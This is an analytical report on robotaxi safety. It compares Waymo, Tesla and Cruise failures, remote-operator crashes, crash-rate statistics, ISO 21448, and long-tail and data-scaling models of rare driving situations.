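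Critics doubt that cameras are enough. A camera records light, so the software has to infer distance. Low sun or heavy spray can also affect several cameras at once. Lidar measures distance directly and has different weaknesses, so it can expose a camera's mistake. A map can supply information that the cameras miss, such as the speed limit on a sign hidden behind a truck.

School zones may be a case where a detailed map would help, since a good map could include speed limits that apply only at certain hours. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The evidence in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) is thin, consisting mainly of links to three videos, and the agency had not yet decided whether to investigate.

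A single network is also harder to fix. Waymo could trace its school bus failures to one software release and change which rule took priority. When one network does most of the driving, engineers often have to retrain it with better examples and check that nothing else has got worse. The billions of miles driven by Tesla's customers help only if Tesla can find the unusual moments in them and the network generalizes from those moments.

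### From a dozen cars to more than a thousand

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Y cars, each with a safety monitor aboard. It began inside a geofence, as Waymo's services do. In July, Musk predicted that Tesla would probably offer autonomous rides to about half the US population by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026). By October he was predicting service in eight to ten metropolitan areas, with no safety drivers in large parts of Austin.

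The company missed both targets. It began removing the monitors in Austin on 22 January 2026, but the whole Austin fleet did not appear to be running without them until August (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Tesla opened service in Dallas and Houston in April. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Miami, Orlando and Tampa opened in July without monitors. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's service still had a human driver using the supervised software.

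Tesla began operating without monitors in six cities in about six months, much faster than Waymo's early expansion, which is some evidence that the network transfers well. But the first deployments were very small. Around June, Tesla had about 16 active cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Three cars in a small zone will encounter few of a city's unusual situations. Musk gave investors a reason for caution: "If we injure even one person, it'll be worldwide headline news."

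On 3 September, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. Carmakers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency wants to know how far Tesla relied on a judgement that some of those standards do not apply to the Cybercab (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). It sent Tesla 21 requests, with answers due by 30 October.

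By December, the Cybercab was operating in Austin and Dallas and was due to start in Miami on the 10th. The whole fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles, according to a crowd-sourced count reported in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari). Some of them may not be carrying passengers. Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas by late November, but riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*).

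The mileage has grown even faster than the number of cities. The September figures in the table come from *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) and *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Total miles claimed | Average per week since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | 380,000 unsupervised | – |
| 3 September | 1 million unsupervised | about 100,000 |
| 30 September | nearly 2 million unsupervised | about 250,000 |
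| 2 December | 10 million "autonomous" | about 890,000 |

The 10 million miles may not be comparable with the earlier figures because, as Kothari points out, Tesla did not explain whether they include supervised rides or testing. In late October, Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla, although Tesla had passed it in Austin for one week (Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). If Waymo was driving about 4.5 million miles a week, Tesla was driving about 640,000. At that pace, Tesla's unsupervised total would have reached nearly 8 million by 2 December. Rapid growth in November or the inclusion of supervised miles could explain the difference.

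### What the crash reports contain

In July, Elluswamy claimed "zero notable incidents" over the first 380,000 unsupervised miles and said any reports involved other road users hitting stationary Teslas. Tesla's own filings with NHTSA contradict this. In May, a Tesla in Dallas turned into a car park entrance at 5 mph and hit a thin metal chain. Another had hit a chain in Austin in much the same way the previous September. Waymo's cars had also had trouble with chains, so Tesla's different design did not avoid that problem.

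Tesla blacked out the descriptions in all its robotaxi crash reports until May 2026. Once it published them, Electrek concluded that inattentive human drivers had caused most of the crashes by rear-ending or sideswiping the Teslas. Waymo's crashes follow a similar pattern.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal data up to September 2026, 19 with monitors aboard and 24 driverless. The driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, which Motorhead presents as a decline in safety.

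Tesla's mileage and crash counts show no sign that its driverless cars got worse. The fleet had driven perhaps half a million unsupervised miles by the end of July, with nine crashes, or one every 55,000 miles. It then drove about 1.5 million in August and September, with 15 crashes, or one every 100,000 miles. The counts are small enough that chance could explain the improvement.

One of the September reports involved an injury claim. A robotaxi with two riders drove over a pothole near a Dallas work zone at about 29 mph, and one rider later reported seeking medical care (The Machine Record, *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*). The Cybercab had eight crashes in roughly its first two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). That number does not give a crash rate without the Cybercab's mileage.

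### When a remote operator drives

Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car directly, which Waymo says it has never done in service. Tesla's letter to Senator Markey in March 2026 describes this as a last resort. An operator can take control only when the car is stopped or moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. The aim is to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Remote driving matters more for the Cybercab, because a police officer cannot get in and drive it away.

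By October, Tesla had reported five crashes in which a remote operator was driving. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes all five.

| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | Tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
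| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV, beside a concrete mixer truck | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster in an alley | 1 mph |

Companies file these federal reports only after a crash, so every remote takeover in them ended in a collision, as Lambert notes. The data would look the same if operators had taken control 10,000 times and crashed five times. Electrek acknowledged in July that nobody could calculate how often takeovers end in a crash, because Tesla does not disclose how often its operators intervene.

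The reports do support a more limited criticism, that a Tesla is probably much more likely to crash, per mile, under remote control than when it drives itself. Remote operators were driving in three of the 24 driverless crashes, but they almost certainly drive far less than an eighth of the miles, because they take over rarely and move slowly. Some of the extra risk comes from the places where cars get stuck, such as a narrow gap beside a concrete mixer, and the slow speeds keep the damage small.

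In four of the five cases, the car had stopped or could not continue before the operator took over. Stopping may satisfy the Level 4 definition, and Motorhead accepts that the crashes do not disqualify Tesla from that level. But Tesla's cars needed a person to get them out of a dead-end street and a narrow alley, which are ordinary parts of a city. According to Motorhead, none of the more than 2,700 crash reports Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 describes a remote operator driving at the time.

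### Too few miles to compare with human drivers

Customers' supervised driving cannot make up for Tesla's short driverless record. Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to its supervised software by the end of September 2026, and the company acknowledges that the software "does not make the vehicle autonomous". In 2025, Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with its driver assistance switched on (Fortune (2026)). A human was responsible for watching the road throughout, so that figure measures how well the person and the software drive together and doesn't show how often the software would have crashed alone.

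The public also knows very little about crashes involving driver assistance. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 reports of these crashes under the federal rules and blacked out almost every description. Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with driver assistance than any other carmaker's, so the large number of reports is not in itself evidence of danger.

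A widely repeated comparison that makes the robotaxis look far worse is unfair to Tesla, because it counts the minor bumps that robotaxi companies must report and human drivers usually don't. In February, *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reported an estimate of one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the human rate. The estimate covered 14 crashes with monitors aboard.

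Injuries are a better measure. At the human rates in Waymo's comparison, drivers would average about eight injury crashes over 2 million miles, or four in Phoenix, where the rate is lowest. If the pothole case was Tesla's only driverless injury case, its cars did better than that. At the Phoenix rate, though, human drivers would have at most one injury crash over that distance about 10 per cent of the time. Tesla's cars may also have driven on slower or easier streets, since as of July they had not used faster routes without a supervisor aboard.

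Tesla's record is far too short to compare its rate of serious injuries with that of human drivers. At the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, drivers would have about 0.4 such crashes over 2 million miles, and about two-thirds of the time they would have none. The 380,000 miles Tesla cited in July are even weaker evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars are no worse than these drivers, Tesla would need about 14 million unsupervised miles without a serious injury (2.996 ÷ 0.21). It has not driven that far, even if all 10 million miles it announced in December were unsupervised. Comparing deaths would take well over 100 million miles.

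## What the failures have in common and where they differ

Tesla's driverless cars have not driven far enough to show which mistakes they repeat, so most of the evidence on rare situations comes from Cruise and Waymo. The table compares their main failures.

| Case | Situation | What failed | Did cars fail together? | Was anyone hurt? | Did the fix hold? | Domain narrowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
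| Cruise dragging | Close to new | Perception, then fallback | No | Yes, a pedestrian | Never tested in public driverless service | Permits suspended |
| Blackout | Familiar signals, rare scale | Human backup, then fallback | Yes | Not known | Not known | For a time |
| Unusual objects | Rare, or familiar in an unusual form | Perception, prediction or response | Two hit the same pickup | Not known | So far for the pickup and pole, not for gates | No |
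| School buses | Common | Rule-following, and once human backup | No | Not known | Not at first, perhaps since March 2026 | No |
| Closed lanes | Known, in varying forms | Perception, ranking of hazards, or both | Yes, up to seven | None reported | No | Yes, freeways dropped |
| Floods | Rare but known | Fallback: the car slowed but did not stop | Two on one morning | Not known | Interim limits only, with gaps | Yes |
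| Hand signals | Familiar, in an unusual form | Rule-following | Not known | One collision, injuries not known | Too early to tell | No |

Few drivers will ever see anything like the Cruise crash or the badly towed pickup, but most experienced drivers have come across roadworks, school buses and dark traffic signals, or at least know how to handle them.

In at least four of the seven cases (the blackout, school buses, floods and hand signals), the cars detected what mattered but then waited too long, moved off too soon or failed to stop. Better sensors alone would have prevented few of these failures.

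The most frequent failures differ from those that have hurt people. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least 24 times in 2026 with no reported injuries, while a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian once.

Waymo's cars share software, but they failed at the same time only when many of them encountered the same road closure or power cut. They also shared a fault in handling school buses, but each car encountered a bus separately, so those failures were spread over months.

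Waymo restricted when or where its cars could drive to deal with freeways and floods, but not to deal with school buses, even though those run at known hours. For hand signals, it relied on a software update, which it finished only on 6 November 2026, according to Claims Journal.

### Known and unknown hazards

The safety standard ISO 21448 covers failures like these, in which a driving system works as designed but causes harm because it is not good enough for the situation. Another standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor. Exponent, the consultancy Cruise hired, found no such fault in the car that dragged the pedestrian, so the crash falls under ISO 21448.

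The official summary of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of shortfall. Engineers may have specified the car's behaviour incompletely, or the system may be unable to do what they specified. A 2021 draft of the standard gives uncommon road signs as an example of a gap in the specification.

The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know about them and whether they make the system behave hazardously. According to Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, engineers must evaluate each known hazard directly and change the system until the risk is acceptable. For unknown hazards, they must show through statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. The size of an area reflects how many scenarios it contains, not how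 much risk they pose, so one common scenario, such as a stopped school bus, can pose more risk than a thousand rare ones.

The towed pickup, the exact sequence of the Cruise crash and the utility pole collision fit best among the unknown and unsafe scenarios. A Waymo hit the pole only because four conditions coincided.

Most of the other hazards were already known. According to Waymo's recall report, the company's internal safety processes had identified collisions with gates and chains as an area for improvement before NHTSA began its investigation in 2024. Closed roads had also caused trouble before. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) mentions a robotaxi that drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. It also describes robotaxis that stopped in large numbers after a concert overloaded the mobile network. A year before the San Francisco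 blackout, the paper raised the question of what would happen if a disaster cut the power to traffic signals.

Stopped school buses are hard to place in the grid. Waymo's engineers knew about them and had presumably classed them as a scenario the cars could handle. The August 2025 software release made that scenario unsafe, or more unsafe than before, and at first no one at the company noticed. A scenario's place in the grid therefore applies only to one version of the software.

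"Out-of-distribution" describes only some of these failures. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives inputs unlike the training data as an example of unknown and unsafe situations, and inputs from outside the operational design domain as an example of known and unsafe ones. An Austin school bus was probably neither kind of input, since Waymo must have had many recordings of buses and its cars were meant to drive on those streets.

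Koopman and Widen criticise ISO 21448 for presuming that engineers can find enough of the hazards before release. If the hazards form a long tail, many will still be undiscovered when the cars go into service. This criticism applies well to the towed pickup, but much less to school buses, gates or the blackout, because engineers could have found those hazards without searching the long tail. The standard also covers remote assistance where it can lead to safety hazards, so an analysis that followed it should have considered what happens when helpers are slow or wrong.

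Almost any failure can seem foreseeable in hindsight if people describe the event broadly enough, so the test should be whether the broad description is enough to determine the right response. "A closed lane" passes this test, because the car should stay out however the crew has marked it.

### How safe cars can keep breaking rules

In Waymo's comparison, its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they have also repeatedly broken rules that protect children and road workers. The crash rate can be low despite these failures because it is an average over all driving, most of which is ordinary.

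A mistake becomes an injury only if someone is in the way:

injuries per mile = encounters per mile × chance of a wrong response × chance that the response injures someone

A count of violations measures the product of the first two terms. The crash rate also includes the last term, so a car that enters a work zone without hitting anyone does not raise that rate.

In autumn 2025, Austin's cameras recorded about 1.5 illegal school bus passes a week, while Waymo's whole fleet was driving about two million miles a week. That is 0.75 passes per million miles, slightly more than Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes. Suppose that one pass in a hundred injured a child:

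added injury crashes: 0.75 ÷ 100 = 0.0075 per million miles

new injury rate: 0.67 + 0.0075 ≈ 0.68 per million miles

Waymo would still report 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But if its cars kept passing buses at that rate while driving 4.5 million miles a week, they would injure a child about once every 30 weeks. The one-in-a-hundred chance that a pass injures a child is invented, but it shows how a good average can hide a serious danger. It also shows why violations are a useful warning, since there would be a hundred passes for every injury.

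The chance of injury also depends on the situation. Children are rarely in the road during ordinary driving, but they often are when a bus has its stop arm out. An engineer who used the average chance of a child being in the road would badly underestimate the danger of passing a bus with its stop arm out. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that ISO 21448 requires engineers to account for such connections when they argue that people are seldom exposed to a hazard.

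Waymo relies mainly on crash rates to judge safety, while its critics and regulators give more weight to particular mistakes, especially repeated ones. When California barred the cars from freeways, the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions, while Waymo stressed that nobody had been hurt near Burlingame (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Austin's school district also judged Waymo by its violations, writing in a letter that the company's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required" (quoted in Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*).

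Koopman and Widen argue that an overall reduction in harm isn't enough. In their thought experiment, driverless cars halve total road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. Many people would reject that trade. Koopman and Widen therefore want companies to meet limits, including on particular behaviours and on who bears the risk, as well as reduce overall harm. NHTSA already works partly this way. It treats a dangerous pattern of behaviour as a possible defect and has not historically weighed it against a vehicle's overall safety. One earlier recall covered a system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

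There is also a good argument for judging the cars by crash rates. Human drivers break the same rules, and five ordinary vehicles passed the Austin bus that a Waymo passed after a remote assistant's mistake. A raw count of violations also has no human benchmark. If regulators removed Waymo's cars from city streets because of the violations, passengers would travel with human drivers instead. By Waymo's figures, that would add about three injury crashes per million miles (3.77 − 0.67). The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the argument doesn't apply there.

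But regulators can usually restrict part of a service instead of allowing or banning all of it. The crash record is the better guide to whether Waymo should operate in a city at all, and violations are better for deciding which roads, hours or behaviours to restrict until the company has a fix. The 2021 draft of ISO 21448 allows engineers to define acceptable risk either way, through accident statistics or a maximum number of incidents.

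California's 2026 rules should produce more evidence about violations. Police can ticket the companies, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*, and the California DMV will collect data on system failures and hard braking.

### When a fallback becomes the hazard

A driverless car's two main fallbacks, stopping and asking a human for help, both depend on the system detecting that something is wrong. Detection was not enough in the flood case, because the car detected the water but only slowed down and kept driving.

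Stopping made things worse during the blackout and near the Golden Gate Bridge, where a Waymo that stopped in a live lane led to a crash between two other vehicles. The problem was already familiar by 2023, when San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, according to Koopman and Widen. Nobody had definitively shown that any of those incidents harmed anyone.

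Moving to a better stopping place can do even more harm, as it did in the Cruise crash. But the Waymo near the bridge would have done less harm if it had found a way off the freeway, so no single default is right for both cases.

Asking a human for help caused delays during the blackout, and in Austin it led a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus to drive on. Cruise's remote staff connected too late to prevent the dragging, though they did not make it worse.

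The two fallbacks, stopping and asking a remote helper, have different weaknesses. A car can stop even when the network or the remote staff are overwhelmed, but it then takes up space that others may need. A remote helper can prevent that if one is available quickly and understands the scene. A car that stops in a traffic lane to wait for a helper has both weaknesses, as the blackout showed.

Companies can't solve this by having cars stop whenever a situation is unclear. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) says the approach behind ISO 21448 aims to reduce unsafe situations while keeping the system reasonably available.

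The response after a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica worked better. According to the NTSB, the remote assistant called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. On a fast road with no sign of anyone near the car, waiting that long to move could cause another crash.

Koopman and Widen suggest simple rules for such conflicts. A robotaxi could leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, even if the software estimates that a collision is unlikely. It could also avoid a street where another robotaxi is stuck. That rule might have kept some of Waymo's cars from queuing behind one another during the blackout. It would not have stopped seven Waymo cars from entering the same closed freeway lanes, because a car that drives into a work zone without detecting a problem does not report that it is stuck.

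## Does more driving use up the rare situations?

On the delay view, driverless cars will need their fallbacks less often as engineers fix each surprise for the whole fleet. Whether the surprises ever run out depends on how many kinds of rare situation there are and how rare each one is.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two imaginary worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. One world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The other has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. In both worlds, engineers drive a billion test miles, meet about 1,000 surprises and fix every kind they have met. In the first world, they meet each kind about ten times, so with luck they can fix them all. In the second, they meet only 1 per cent of the kinds, and fixing those increases the distance between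 surprises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million.

Koopman calls this problem the heavy tail ceiling. A tail is heavy when very rare kinds of event together make up a large share of all events. According to *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), if the tail is heavy, a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make the cars acceptably safe. The cars would also have to detect and cope with situations that nobody had foreseen.

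### The chance that the next surprise is new

A company could use its own records to find out which of these worlds is closer to reality. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, set out the mathematics:

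chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ events seen so far

To see why this works, suppose we add the next event to the record and shuffle all the events. Each event is equally likely to come last, and the last event is of a new kind only if no other event is of the same kind. So the chance that it is of a new kind is the share of events that are the only one of their kind.

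In Koopman's world with 100 kinds of surprise, hardly any kind would have appeared exactly once after 1,000 surprises, so the next surprise would almost certainly be of a familiar kind. In the world with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, and the next would have a 99 per cent chance of being of a new kind.

The estimate assumes that events are independent, so a company would have to count a power cut that affects hundreds of cars as one event. The answer also depends on what counts as one kind of situation. If engineers treat every arrangement of cones as a separate kind, most kinds will appear only once. But if software that has learned from one closed lane can handle others, closed lanes are effectively one kind for that car. Software that generalises better will therefore meet fewer new kinds of situation over the same number of miles.

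### How fast first encounters fall

Koopman's two worlds are extreme because all the surprises in each are equally rare. In a more realistic model, the frequency of the k-th most common kind of surprise is proportional to k^(−1/a), where a is between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5, the tenth most common kind occurs a hundredth as often as the most common. If a is 0.9, it occurs about a thirteenth as often, so rare kinds make up a much larger share of the total.

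After n events, a fleet will have met most of the kinds whose frequency is above about 1/n. Leaving out constants, the rarest of these is the k-th kind, where:

k^(−1/a) = 1/n

k = n^a

The number of kinds the fleet has met therefore grows as n^a. The rate of first encounters is the slope of that curve, which falls as n^(a−1). The Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by n, falls at the same rate because that number also grows as n^a. If unusual events occur at a steady rate per mile, n is proportional to miles driven, so the same scaling applies to miles.

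| a | Fall in first encounters per mile after ten times the miles | Miles needed to halve the rate | Miles needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |
| 0.7 | 2-fold | 10 times as many | about 2,200 times as many |
| 0.9 | 1.26-fold | about 1,000 times as many | 10 billion times as many |

To cut the rate to a tenth of what it was after 271 million miles, Waymo would need about 27 billion miles if a is 0.5. That would take more than a century at the fleet's September 2026 pace, but a little over two years with a fleet 50 times as large. If a is 0.9, Waymo would need 2.7 billion billion miles. All Americans together drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so they would take about 900,000 years to drive that far.

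Outsiders do not know the value of *a* for robotaxis because they do not have the companies' records of unusual events. A company could estimate *a* from a long record, because it equals the fraction of the recorded kinds of event that appear exactly once.

### Growing fleets and new places

If a fleet's total mileage triples every year and a is 0.5, first encounters per mile fall by 42 per cent a year, but the yearly number of first encounters rises by 73 per cent. If a is 0.9, the rate per mile falls by only 10 per cent a year and the yearly number rises by 169 per cent. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman attributes the growing concern about edge cases to this kind of expansion, with more vehicles driving more miles in more cities.

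New cities and road types also change which situations the cars meet. Suppose a fleet has driven 250 million miles on city streets and 1 million on freeways. Suppose also that the two kinds of road share no unusual situations but have otherwise similar tails, with a equal to 0.5 on both. The rate of first encounters would then be about 16 times as high on freeways as in the city (the square root of 250). If the fleet then did a tenth of its driving on freeways, its overall rate would be about 2.5 times the rate on city streets alone. The actual jump would be smaller because many situations occur on both kinds of road. Such a jump fits the bounded view, but it also fits the delay view if the rate then falls again.

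A new vehicle with different sensors can have the same effect, and so can a software release that changes how the car handles a familiar scene. Local habits also matter. Koopman's examples include chairs that people put out to reserve parking spaces and students who race across a busy road a few minutes before class.

### Where a ceiling could come from

In this model, the rate of first encounters never levels off. It keeps falling towards zero, however slowly, so a permanent ceiling has to come from something else. A simple way to include one is to add a constant:

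failure rate = c × n^(a−1) + f

The constant c sets the starting level, and f is a floor that extra miles do not lower. On the ceiling view, f is above the acceptable rate, while on the delay view it is below, and the curve crosses the acceptable rate at a mileage companies can reach. If a is close to 0.9, the curve may cross only after so many miles that the delay has the same practical effect as a ceiling.

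A floor could come from changes in the world. If new kinds of situation keep appearing on the streets at a steady rate, the rate of first encounters cannot fall below that. A floor could also come from fixes that fail. If a tenth of the fixes never work in Koopman's world of 100 kinds of situation, the fleet's cars will still mishandle a situation once every 10 million miles, even after the fleet has met every kind. This floor may not be permanent, because engineers can try again, as Waymo did with school buses.

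Koopman suspects that fixes fail partly because companies increasingly use a single end-to-end network, like Tesla's, which is harder to correct. Koopman calls this speculation. Waymo's school bus failures don't clearly support it, because the company traced them to a specific software release.

Learning a rare situation may also take many examples. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) analyses a small network that learns from one example at a time. Most of the examples are common scenes with two equally good answers, and each example shows one of the two at random. This randomness keeps disturbing the network, while a rare scene only occasionally pushes it in the right direction. If a scene makes up a share p of the examples, the total helpful push after T examples is proportional to pT, and the noise to √T. The network therefore needs a number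 of examples proportional to 1/p², so a scene that is half as common takes four times as much data to learn.

With the same tail as before, the error then falls as n^(−(1−a)/2), half the exponent for first encounters. If a is 0.5, ten times the data would cut the error by a factor of 1.8 instead of 3.2. The result comes from a deliberately simple network that receives examples in their natural proportions, but engineers can show rare examples more often. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also have a commercial interest in the argument, because their company, Mobileye, sells driving technology and promotes its own way around the problem.

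### How a car reacts to something new

The harm from a surprise depends on how the car responds. If engineers made the car ten times less likely to respond dangerously to unfamiliar situations, the harm from first encounters would immediately fall tenfold. To get the same reduction from mileage alone, a fleet would need to drive 100 times the miles if a is 0.5, and 10 billion times if a is 0.9. The heavier the tail, the more a company gains from making cars respond sensibly to unfamiliar situations in general, compared with adding fixes for particular ones.

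Some unfamiliar situations lie far outside the training data, as snow does for a car trained in Phoenix. Others lie between familiar ones. For example, a car trained on wet and dry roads may treat a damp road as either. Koopman considers new combinations of ordinary things harder still. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign may be waiting to cross, so the car should stop, let them cross and drive on. A construction worker holding a stop sign on a portable pole looks similar, but the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round.

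Human drivers meet new situations too, and often slow down to give themselves time to think. A car can do the same only if it detects that something is wrong, and Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in these cases, so he regards remote assistants as essential to safety. He thinks companies are at least a decade from catching enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, if they ever do.

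Koopman also defines an edge case as anything the training data don't cover well enough, so any mistake a car makes without a faulty part counts as one. This is a useful warning to companies that dismiss failures as rare. But even a stopped school bus, which is a common sight, would be an edge case if a car mishandled it, so counting such failures can't show how heavy the tail of rare situations is.

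### What happens when driving models get more data

Optimists argue that large models learn general driving skills. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), models trained on millions of hours of driving respond appropriately to construction zones, emergency vehicles and odd pedestrian behaviour that nobody programmed them to handle. Researchers have tested parts of this idea with recordings and simulators, but none of the experiments below counts failures in rare situations on public roads.

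These experiments use two main kinds of test. In an open-loop test, a model predicts a path and researchers measure how far that path is from the one a person drove. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator, so one mistake can lead to another.

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours (5.6 million miles) of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers to train 84 models of different sizes. The models predicted the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users from the previous five seconds. Prediction error fell steadily as the researchers increased computing power, along with model size and data.

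They also adapted the models to drive a car in 30-second simulations. A run counted as a failure if the car collided with something or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Failures also fell, which is encouraging because earlier studies had often found that better predictions did not lead to better driving. But the total counts a stalled car the same as a collision, and it does not show how results changed in the rarest scenes.

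In both the predictions and the simulations, a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results better than one that falls to zero. The level it approaches resembles the floor f, but it doesn't establish a limit on safety. Part of it may reflect people's unpredictability, since no model can predict with certainty which of two reasonable manoeuvres a driver will choose. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect it comes mainly from limited data, overlapping examples and the simplified description of each scene. They also caution that they tested too narrow a range of amounts of computation to establish a law for driving performance.

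They also found that models trained only on data from the other road users around Waymo's cars could predict how Waymo's own cars would move, which may offer a way to get more data. Ten miles of observing others were as useful for training as two or three miles of Waymo's own driving.

An apparent limit can also come from the model. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers trained a small camera-based model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. They estimated that improving its predictions by another 1 per cent would take about 4,000 more hours, and that a 5 per cent improvement would take 273,000 more. But a larger model matched the small one's best result with 63 per cent less data, or about 3,000 hours.

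The simulator results were worse. On two quiet highway routes, the distance the models drove before leaving the road levelled off at about a kilometre after 256 hours of training data, and enlarging the part of the network that plans the path did not help. One reason is that a model trained to imitate good drivers seldom sees how to recover from a mistake. A robotaxi company would never deploy such a weak model, but the experiment shows that average error can fall without the driving getting better.

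### Adding rare examples and leaving them out

In the 8,192-hour study, about 92 per cent of the data was lane keeping, so we can learn little about rare situations from its average error. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) looked more closely at particular situations, using 4 million examples sorted into 23 types. Overall, ten times the data cut the average distance error by about 35 per cent. In simulation, the safety score rose quickly at first and then more slowly.

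The researchers then added examples of two types their model handled badly, while keeping the total amount of data the same. Increasing one type from 643 examples to 2,569 cut the model's error on it by 23 per cent, and increasing the other from 4,972 to 21,836 cut the error by 33 per cent. A few thousand well-chosen examples can therefore help more than a huge amount of ordinary driving. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*. By estimating which kinds of data would help most, they did better than other selection methods on a score for obeying driving rules, with up to 80 per cent less data.

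Targeted data helps only with situations that engineers know about. In a better test of generalisation, the 2024 study removed two types of situation from training altogether: steering around an obstacle at highway speed and waiting to turn. A model trained on 50,000 examples did poorly on both. With 2 million examples, the performance gap between these and similar familiar situations narrowed sharply, and the model handled the highway obstacles better than some situations it had trained on. It had apparently combined fast driving with steering around obstacles at low speed.

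This is evidence for the delay view, because many edge cases are new combinations of familiar parts. But the researchers chose situations whose parts were in the training data, and they measured distance from a human driver's path. The result does not show what the model would do if a crucial part was missing from that data, or if an ordinary object had a new meaning, like the stop sign in a worker's hand.

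### Waymo's test of unusual scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that Waymo published for testing models on unusual scenes. It contains 4,021 short recordings of events such as construction detours, flooded roads, cyclists losing control and animals. In a trial of the selection method on 6.4 million miles of driving, software picked out 6,888 miles as unusual. Human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of those miles, or roughly 0.03 per cent of the total.

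These scenes are rare for one driver but not for a large fleet. At 4.5 million miles a week, Waymo's cars would drive about 1,350 of them in such scenes. The hardest surprises Koopman describes come up once in 100 billion miles, so the dataset tests the more common part of the long tail.

For each scene, people rate three possible paths from 0 to 10. A model whose path stays close enough to one of these gets that path's rating. If the model's path strays, the score falls, to a minimum of 4. The table gives scores from Xu and colleagues and from two later papers, *NativeDrive* (2026) and *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). A vision-language model is a network already trained on large collections of images and text, which may give it knowledge of objects that seldom appear in driving data.

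| Driving model | Type | Published | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | Small image network | 2025 | 7.54 |
| AutoVLA | Vision-language model | 2025 | 7.56 |
| HMVLM | Vision-language model | 2025 | 7.74 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion model, which refines random paths | 2025 | 7.78 |
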